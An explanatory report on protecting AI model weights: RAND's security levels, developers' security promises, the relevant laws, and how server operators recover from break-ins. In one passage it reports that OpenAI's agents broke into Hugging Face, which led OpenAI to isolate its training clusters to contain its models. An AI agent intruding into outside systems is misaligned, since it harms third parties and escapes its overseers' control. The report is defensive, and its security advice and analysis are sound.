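Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published promises about protecting their model weights, but outsiders can check little of what the companies have done. Anthropic's promises are the most specific. In 2025 it promised to stop most criminals and some insiders from stealing its weights, but explicitly excluded state hackers who target the company. RAND's five security levels are the usual standard for assessing such promises. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet withstand the most determined state attacks.

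### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and keys, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less protected copy. The other five cover attacks on AI software, eavesdropping, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. The attacks range from guessing passwords to taking over the site by military force.

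RAND looked for evidence that someone had used each method in a real attack and found it for the vast majority. It kept a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts said they knew of real cases that were not public.

Some of the methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others target employees outside work. The break-in at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

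Malware helps with many of these attacks, but a developer that stopped all malware could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer or a stolen disk. RAND therefore warns that spending more on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in defenses against another.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, and defines each security level by the class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the table lists only some of what each level adds.

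| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password; access logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
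| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; equipment made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier; eight independent layers |

SL2 mostly means applying basic security measures to every system. It would probably have stopped most of the recorded infections of AI servers, since the attackers typically used open interfaces or known flaws and did not care whose server they entered.

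At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker already has some advantage, such as an employee's access or a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The developer therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and adds a second layer of security in case the first fails. These measures restrain both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has taken over an honest employee's computer.

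States can have many zero-days at once, so at SL4 a developer no longer trusts software or general-purpose equipment at the most critical points. It builds the protections at those points into hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

SL5 also requires sacrifices in reliability. It prohibits engineers from connecting an outside device to diagnose a failure in the isolated system, even an urgent one. It also prohibits the developer from keeping an alternative way to recover the encryption keys. Strict secrecy can therefore make accidental loss more likely, and limits on the number of copies may leave a developer with fewer backups after a ransomware attack. RAND's levels measure only protection against theft, so they don't account for this loss of reliability.

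RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. Weights are hardest to protect while customers are using the model, because the servers that hold them need some connection to the outside. RAND recommended developing devices that would hold the weights and permit only the operations a model needs. It expected developers to need help from national security agencies to implement all of SL5.

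### How reliable is the scale?

RAND based the levels mainly on the judgement of 32 experts it interviewed, including security staff and other senior employees of leading AI companies, government specialists, and experts on insider threats. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 protection.

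Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND combined the answers into a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. It then generally placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method that defence was meant to stop. Eight methods scored above 1 only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals might overlook them.

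Each score describes a single operation. If many attackers try, the chance that one succeeds is higher:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts, which the formula treats as independent. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is about 64%. A defence that stops most attacks can therefore still fail when a target is attacked many times.

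The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and about the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people a developer should allow to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a low number unnecessary or unworkable. The experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

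Public evidence can't settle these disagreements, because it covers only attacks that someone has discovered and disclosed. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign. Weights would be much harder to protect from the developer's own government.

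Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the recommended benchmarks "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND expects to correct them and says they are neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance. The measures for each level are estimates of the minimum a system would need. A developer could install every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal syndicate, or stop the syndicate with different measures. A company that claims to have reached a level could therefore mean either that it has installed the measures, which an auditor can check, or that it could stop the attackers, which nobody can fully test.

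### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a different standard from RAND's SL3. It covers both theft of the weights and attempts to misuse a model through its normal interface. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, but could not rule that out.

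The security part of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls, including the limits on outgoing traffic.

One of the controls requires two people to approve access to the weights. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to authorise each request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. Malware that took over one employee's account would be less likely to reach the weights.

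Another control, allowlisting, lets company computers run only approved programs. Anthropic says that allowlisting and its monitoring software block less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting would probably do less against a poisoned package like the one that spread through LiteLLM, because the hidden code ran inside Python, a program that AI developers need. Anthropic has separate checks for packages.

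Programmers must also sign their changes to the most sensitive code, and some changes need additional reviews. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees for security, and reported 5.2%, including those in "security-adjacent" roles.

Outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds several general security certificates, such as ISO 27001, and hires specialists to attack its systems. These checks are useful, but Anthropic's report does not give the results of the simulated attacks, and a certificate does not show which attackers a company could stop. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so the controls did not yet apply everywhere.

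Some of these measures resemble ones that RAND assigns to different levels, with approval by several people at SL3 and strict allowlisting at SL4. RAND's SL4 also requires hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic does not say that hardware enforces its own limits. A developer can therefore have some measures from a high level while missing others from a lower one.

### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

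Anthropic meant ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most ordinary insiders, along with state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It did not mean ASL-3 to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks using zero-days.

The company excluded these groups because ASL-3 concerned the danger that a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make the excluded groups much more dangerous. That expectation is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists, but it does not address the concern that a state could steal a model for hacking or to help its own AI companies catch up.

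ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined this group by access rather than skill, as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats in general, so Anthropic promised less than SL3 in this respect.

The exclusion could also weaken protection against criminal groups, which Anthropic promised to stop. These groups often break in by taking over an employee's account or computer, which gives them the employee's access. Two-person approval should make such an attack harder. But if many technical employees can request access to the relevant systems, a defence that is weak against those employees may also be weak against someone impersonating them.

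These definitions come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Under the older version, Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate protection. Semafor reported that version 3 dropped the promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. The 2025 documents are therefore good evidence of the controls Anthropic built, but not of all its current promises.

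### Could a cloud company's staff take Claude's weights?

Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run copies of the model in their own data centres. In late 2025, critics argued that this arrangement probably put Anthropic in breach of ASL-3.

The critics start from Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage teams, which stated no exception for its cloud partners. Copies of the weights appear to be in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at a cloud company ordered a theft, employees could get physical access to the servers and alter records to hide their visits. A skilled team with unlimited physical access could then probably extract the weights from a running server. The critics concluded that Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had promised to stop.

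They argued that the standard described which attackers Anthropic could stop, whether or not those attackers had a good reason to try. They did not claim that theft by a cloud company was likely. A cloud company that stole from a customer would risk criminal charges and the loss of its other customers' trust.

Anthropic replied that it applied ASL-3 everywhere it deployed its models, including its partners' clouds, and had made no exceptions. It had already said that partners must have equivalent controls, such as approval for access to deployed models and protection against insiders. It would not discuss arrangements with particular companies.

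People at Anthropic also argued that the standard did not cover this kind of theft because the standard excluded sophisticated insiders. The critics answered that few readers would count an Amazon or Google executive as an Anthropic insider. The policy's list of covered attackers refers to "internal employees", which supports the critics' reading. But security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including contractors and partners.

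The two sides later came closer on this point. One defender of Anthropic said he understood the exclusion to apply to people with permission to access the weights. He thought ASL-3 did cover cloud employees who had access to the machines but no permission to access the weights, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. The two sides still disagreed about whether those employees could get the weights.

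A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own administrators cannot read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critics replied that people with physical access had repeatedly defeated such protections. They also noted that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs on confidential computing recommended measures that most data centres did not yet have.

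The critics have the better argument about the wording, since a company that promises to stop corporate spies should say which ones it excludes. Their claim about theft is harder to assess. The attack in *TEE.fail* required control of the operating system as well as physical access, and the researchers did not use it to take a model's weights. Neither Anthropic nor its partners have published the details needed to determine whether a cloud company's staff could do that.

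### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the company's protections for its unpublished model weights. They include encryption in storage and during transfer, approval by several people, detailed logs, and physical inspections of data centres. Only authorised staff can work with the weights, through interfaces that limit how fast they can do so. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, monitors them for unusual activity, and has outside assessors test its security.

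Many of these measures resemble Anthropic's, but the framework does not specify a RAND level or which classes of attacker the protection should stop. An outsider could in principle check whether OpenAI encrypts its weights, but has no stated goal for judging whether the measures are sufficient.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Safeguards during development matter for theft because an intruder can steal a model before its release.

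OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now trains its leading models without live internet access, behind barriers that isolate the whole cluster. OpenAI made this change after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the purpose was to contain the models. The barriers should also make it harder for a human thief to send weights out.

OpenAI says the stricter security required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays to its research. This supports the RAND experts who expected high security to slow research. The change also shows that a leading developer can isolate its training systems within months if it considers the danger serious enough. Completely isolating the servers that answer customers' requests, however, would end the service.

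Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, used RAND's scale directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. These recommendations are easier to compare with RAND's measures than OpenAI's list is, but they don't show that the company has reached the recommended levels.

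### What levels have developers reached?

No public audit assigns a RAND level to any of these companies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that most AI developers are at SL2 or SL3. It argues that they will need SL5 to resist a leading state, and that reaching it could take five years of research and enormous investment. The estimate is plausible given the measures that companies describe, but outsiders must rely largely on those descriptions. It may also be out of date, particularly for OpenAI's training systems.

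The essay also explains why companies might spend too little on security. The developer pays for it and accepts the delays, while much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. The essay therefore favours a partnership between companies and governments, although it acknowledges that government involvement has its own risks.

The SL5 Task Force is trying to help AI companies reach SL5, the highest security level, sooner. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the task force is doing research and building prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, and that the Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure computing clusters. This work could be valuable because RAND's SL5 is a list of goals, some of which require equipment that did not exist in 2024. Prototypes would show how much speed and convenience a developer has to give up to meet them.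 Neither project is evidence that any company has reached SL5.

Even SL5 for weights would leave a developer's research methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate set of five levels for these.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have introduced rules that affect the security of model weights, but none of these rules requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level.

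California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement.

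The California law does not set a minimum standard for this protection or require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks the law, for instance by ignoring its own framework. A company may therefore find it easier to comply if it promises less.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, or if it meets another part of the definition. A company could therefore discover that someone had copied its model and have no duty under this provision to tell the state. This is one reason why the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

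New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring companies to publish a framework that includes their security practices. It gives them less time than California does to report safety incidents, normally 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

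The EU's AI Act goes further by directly requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for each model and the physical equipment it runs on. The law does not define "adequate" in detail. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then has to take measures suited to that goal, such as encrypting weights, restricting the interfaces to them and having outsiders test its defences. OpenAI lists its protections under much the same headings as the code. Unlike California's law, the code also asks companies to report serious security breaches involving a model, including the theft of its weights, normally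 within five days and even if no one has been hurt.

The code does not require these protections for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits the argument that stealing a model matters less when criminals already have one as good. Under this exemption, the release of a strong open-weight model can end a company's commitment to protect a weaker closed one, although the company would still have commercial reasons to guard it.

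The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than California's. But the Office would need staff who understand both AI systems and nation-state hacking to judge whether a developer's protection is adequate, and much of its evidence would still come from the developer.

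## What should the operator of an AI server do before and after an infection?

An operator can block most of the recorded attacks by keeping management interfaces off the internet, requiring logins, installing security fixes within days and limiting what each program can reach. The operator also needs a trusted record of what the weight files should contain, and a backup that nobody can change from the server. After an infection, the operator has to cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild the server from clean software, because the credentials and the intruder's changes can survive patching and restarting. These measures mostly take staff time, so an organisation that runs a single open-weight or fine-tuned model can carry them out.

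### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

All three systems in Microsoft's August 2026 study accepted connections from the internet. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered through these exposed interfaces, though it could not tell which flaw let them run code in RAGFlow.

| System | Likely way in | What the attackers did | How they kept access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway | A flaw that ran callers' commands, possibly combined with one that bypassed the login | Copied keys and database records, and installed a miner | A login key, scheduled tasks and files locked against deletion |
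| RAGFlow, a document-search system | An unidentified flaw | Recorded model providers' keys as administrators entered them | Code that loaded each time the service started |
| Kestra, a workflow engine | A flaw that bypassed the login | Read other containers' secrets and installed a miner | A miner that kept running after they disconnected |

Several days before the RAGFlow attackers ran any code, they made the server contact an outside address, probably to test whether they could control it. An operator who monitored outgoing connections might have noticed this in time.

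Kestra is built to run tasks, so once the attackers had bypassed the login, they could create a workflow that ran their commands. They later saved stolen data in Kestra's own storage, where they could presumably collect it through the same open interface. If so, limits on outgoing connections would not have stopped them.

Microsoft advises operators to protect a gateway as carefully as the systems that control all an organisation's accounts. It sells products that monitor such systems, but most of its advice works without them.

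### Keeping strangers out

Attackers start by finding an interface on an exposed server that accepts commands. The operator can prevent this by making management interfaces reachable only from a private network, which staff join through an encrypted connection. This would have stopped ShadowRay 2.0's jobs from reaching Ray, whether or not Ray's open interface counts as a flaw.

A login requirement blocks attackers from using the server's interface. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that Cybernews researchers found 98 installations of Open WebUI, a web page for using language models, that required no login. Attackers had already compromised 45 of them, and only 11 were working normally with no sign of an intrusion. More than 2,000 other installations let anyone create an account. A login gives little protection if strangers can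 register, so the researchers recommend that an administrator approve each new account.

The LiteLLM flaw that PoeLLM probably used let even a user with the most limited key run commands on the server, which shows why accounts also need different permissions. According to LiteLLM, the fix allows only administrators to use the function and limits it to a short list of programs. The list includes Python and Docker, which can run almost anything, so the administrator check probably matters more than the list.

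### Six months after the LiteLLM fix

LiteLLM fixed this flaw in version 1.83.7 in April 2026 and said that exploiting it required a valid key, so an operator might reasonably have delayed the update. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that attackers could bypass the key check through a flaw in Starlette, a web component that LiteLLM uses, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. PoeLLM was still infecting new servers when Lumen published its findings in October, according to Tom's Hardware.

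Operators who updated in April had to update again. The Hacker News (2026) describes three more LiteLLM flaws that together let an ordinary user take over the server. The complete fix came in version 1.83.14, released on 2 May.

Attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media. Microsoft reports that the time between disclosure and attack has generally shrunk to a few days. One reason is that attackers can study a fix to find where the flaw was.

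Updating immediately has its own risk, because attackers twice published poisoned versions of LiteLLM in 2026. Each was available for a few hours at most, so an operator who waited a few days after release to install routine updates would have avoided both. Security fixes can't wait that long, but an operator can still read the notice, check that the release is genuine, and install it within about a day. Until then, blocking the vulnerable function may be enough. For the April flaw, this meant blocking two web addresses that the gateway used to test connections.

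Operators should also specify the exact version of the software they download. In October, LiteLLM's poisoned container was labeled "latest", so a server that automatically downloaded the latest version could have received it.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Some attackers will get in anyway. The next precautions limit what they can do from the program they have entered.

An inference server should run under its own account, with permission to read the weights but not to change them. Malware that enters through the server then can't encrypt or replace the files unless it gains more permissions. The server also shouldn't be able to write to the model registry, where one altered file could reach every other server.

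Containers should have no access to the Docker socket, the control channel that let the Kestra attackers read other containers' secrets. If a tool needs the socket, the operator can run it on a separate machine that has no weights or important credentials.

Restricting outgoing connections makes it harder for malware on a server to download more malware, contact a mining pool or send out stolen data. Microsoft recommends blocking every outgoing connection except those on a short list. An inference server may need to reach only the gateway and the registry. The gateway also has to reach the model providers. A server that answers users' requests rarely needs GitHub or GitLab, where ShadowRay 2.0 and PoeLLM got their instructions.

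A list of permitted outbound addresses is more reliable than a person reading logs. The malware in LiteLLM's October release sent stolen data to a "healthcheck" address on litellm.dev, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). An administrator might have taken this for normal traffic, but a list of only the model providers' addresses would not have included it.

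Credentials are harder to protect because the gateway has to use them. Microsoft recommends storing the providers' keys in a separate secrets service instead of the gateway's settings, and giving each team its own key with a spending limit. With separate storage, the attackers in the LiteLLM case would have found fewer keys in the settings, though an intruder who controls the gateway can probably still request a key from the service. The service can record such requests and makes keys faster to replace. A spending limit reduces the loss from a stolen team key, but the operator should also set a limit with the provider, since a thief with the provider's key can bypass the gateway.

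Logs may contain credentials too. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy users' API keys into its spending records in plain text. Anyone with access to those records could have read the keys.

### Weight files that cannot run code

Operators can avoid the danger of pickle files by accepting only formats that hold nothing but data, such as safetensors. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists each table of weights with its size, number format and position in the file. The rest of the file consists of the weights.

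If a model is available only as a pickle file, the operator can convert it on a temporary machine that has no credentials or network connection, then delete the machine. PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build models, now loads pickle files in a restricted mode by default. But researchers bypassed an earlier version of this mode, so converting the file is safer.

A safe format protects only against code in the weight file. Some models come with separate Python programs that the user has to run, as did the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such programs only if the user allows it, and an operator should read the code before allowing it to run. A safe format also does not stop an attacker from putting altered weights in the file.

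### Checking weights before loading them

A cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a whole file, can reveal altered weights. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 256-bit hash, which changes completely if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

Weights normally stay the same while a model is in service, so any change to the files is suspicious. Checking a 14-gigabyte model takes about 14 seconds at a reading speed of one gigabyte per second, which is short compared with the minute or more a model can take to start.

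A hash stored next to the weights is of little use against an intruder, who can change the file and then replace the hash. A digital signature prevents this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign models of any size or format. The signing program calculates a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list with a private key:

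signature = Sign(private key, list of hashes)

Before loading the model, the server checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. It should refuse to load the model if either check fails. An attacker can also change a model's behaviour through its tokenizer and settings, so the list can include those files as well as the weights.

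An organisation that fine-tunes a model has to sign its own version. It should sign the model as soon as training ends, on a machine other than the inference server, and keep the private key away from that server. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a tool that signs or checks a model with one command.

An intruder with administrator rights on the machine that runs the check can turn the check off, replace the public key, or alter the model in memory after it has been checked. After a break-in, the operator therefore has to repeat the check on a clean machine.

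### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key or signing system approved these exact files, but the files may still be unsafe. The developer may have trained the model on poisoned data, or an intruder may have altered the weights before the developer signed them. A signed pickle file can still run harmful code. An old version with a known problem keeps its valid signature, so the operator also has to check that the files are the intended version.

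Ordinary software can carry its publisher's signature and still be malicious. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its containers so that users could check where they came from (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). In October, attackers took control of the release system, which LiteLLM said then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Users who checked only the signature could have accepted it.

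An operator who checked the container's build record could have rejected the container, because the record named its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key and switched to keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the system that made it. Thieves can no longer steal a permanent key, but intruders who control the release system could probably still use it to sign malware.

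### Backups that an intruder cannot change

A signature can reveal damaged weights, but to restore them the operator needs a copy that the server's accounts can't alter or delete. A disk that stays disconnected is enough for a small organisation. Many cloud storage services offer a lock that prevents anyone, including the account's administrator, from changing a file before a set date. Either would protect against ransomware such as ENCFORGE, though the lock would have to last until the operator discovers the attack.

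Weights are easier to back up than a database, because one copy after each training run is enough. The operator should include the tokenizer, settings, signed list and training data, and should occasionally load the model from the backup to check that it works. Old copies are worth keeping, since a recent one may have been made after the intruder arrived. If the weights are private, each backup is another copy that someone could steal, so the operator should encrypt it and store the key elsewhere.

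### Why patching and restarting are not enough

A patch closes the flaw the intruder used, but it does not remove a login key, scheduled task or miner the intruder left behind, or cancel stolen passwords. In the RAGFlow case, updating the application might have overwritten the attackers' hidden code, but an operator could not have relied on this. The attackers would still have had every key they had recorded.

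Restarting an infected server as a precaution can make the situation worse. If an intruder has changed the weight files since the model started, the running model may keep giving normal answers until a restart loads the altered weights.

### A recovery, step by step

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model. It serves the model with vLLM on one machine and runs a LiteLLM gateway on another. It keeps a signed list of the model's hashes and an offline backup. Its monitoring software then reports that the gateway has opened a command shell and contacted an unknown address. Either event alone could be routine maintenance, but Microsoft advises treating such a combination as a probable break-in.

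The company first isolates both machines. It blocks their network connections, except to a computer used for the investigation, and sets the orchestrator not to restart or replace them. It leaves the machines on because their memory may contain traces of the malware and, if the files are damaged, the last good copy of the weights.

Next, the company preserves evidence by copying the memory, disks and logs. These may show when the intruder arrived, and therefore which backups and software the company can trust. Logs on the machine may be incomplete. The October attackers, for example, used one of LiteLLM's own accounts to delete records of the malicious release. Sending logs to a separate system as they are created reduces this risk.

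Someone else should start revoking credentials at the same time. After LiteLLM's October release, thieves began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after taking them, according to Help Net Security. Working from a clean computer, the company revokes the model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and team keys, the database password, cloud tokens, login keys, and any credentials in the logs. It does not enter the new credentials on the old machines, where a hook like the one in RAGFlow could capture them too.

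The company then tests that each old credential no longer works. The October attack on LiteLLM shows what can happen without this test. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May. The team noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to steal a token that gave full control of the project's code. The malicious version was released 11 days later and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

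The company now rebuilds both servers from clean images, which are copies of the operating system and its programs saved before the break-in. It installs the security fixes and closes the route the intruder used before reconnecting anything. Cleaning the old system would be riskier. The October malware ran whenever Python started, so even removing the package with Python's normal tool would have run it again. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that users had to delete the harmful files by other means first, and that finding none of the known files did not prove a machine was clean. If the company used Kubernetes, it might have to rebuild every machine in the cluster. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the March malware tried to place containers with wide powers on all of them.

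To verify the weights, the company copies them to a clean machine without loading the model and compares their hashes with the signed list. If any hash differs, it keeps the altered files as evidence and restores the backup, which it checks in the same way. It also checks the model registry, since the new server might otherwise download an altered copy. Without a signed list, the company could compare an unmodified open-weight model with the publisher's hashes. For its own fine-tuned model, it would have to rely on a backup from before the break-in or retrain the model.

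The company then tests the model with a set of questions whose answers it recorded before the attack. Rounding can cause small differences, but a large change needs an explanation. The company also sends the same questions both through the gateway and directly to the inference server. If the answers differ, the gateway could be adding hidden instructions or sending requests to another model. These tests can't replace the hash check because they can't rule out a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

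Finally, the company restarts the service for a few users and watches its outgoing connections, running programs and GPU use before admitting everyone. Returning to full service may take longer than the technical work alone. After the March attack, LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week while outside investigators examined its systems and staff rebuilt the release process, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*.

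The new process allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish a release. LiteLLM had loosened this rule in the week of the October attack so that two engineers could publish fixes every day. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the malicious release and another's to approve it. A company that has to relax a precaution after a recovery should set a date for restoring it and watch the affected system more closely until then.
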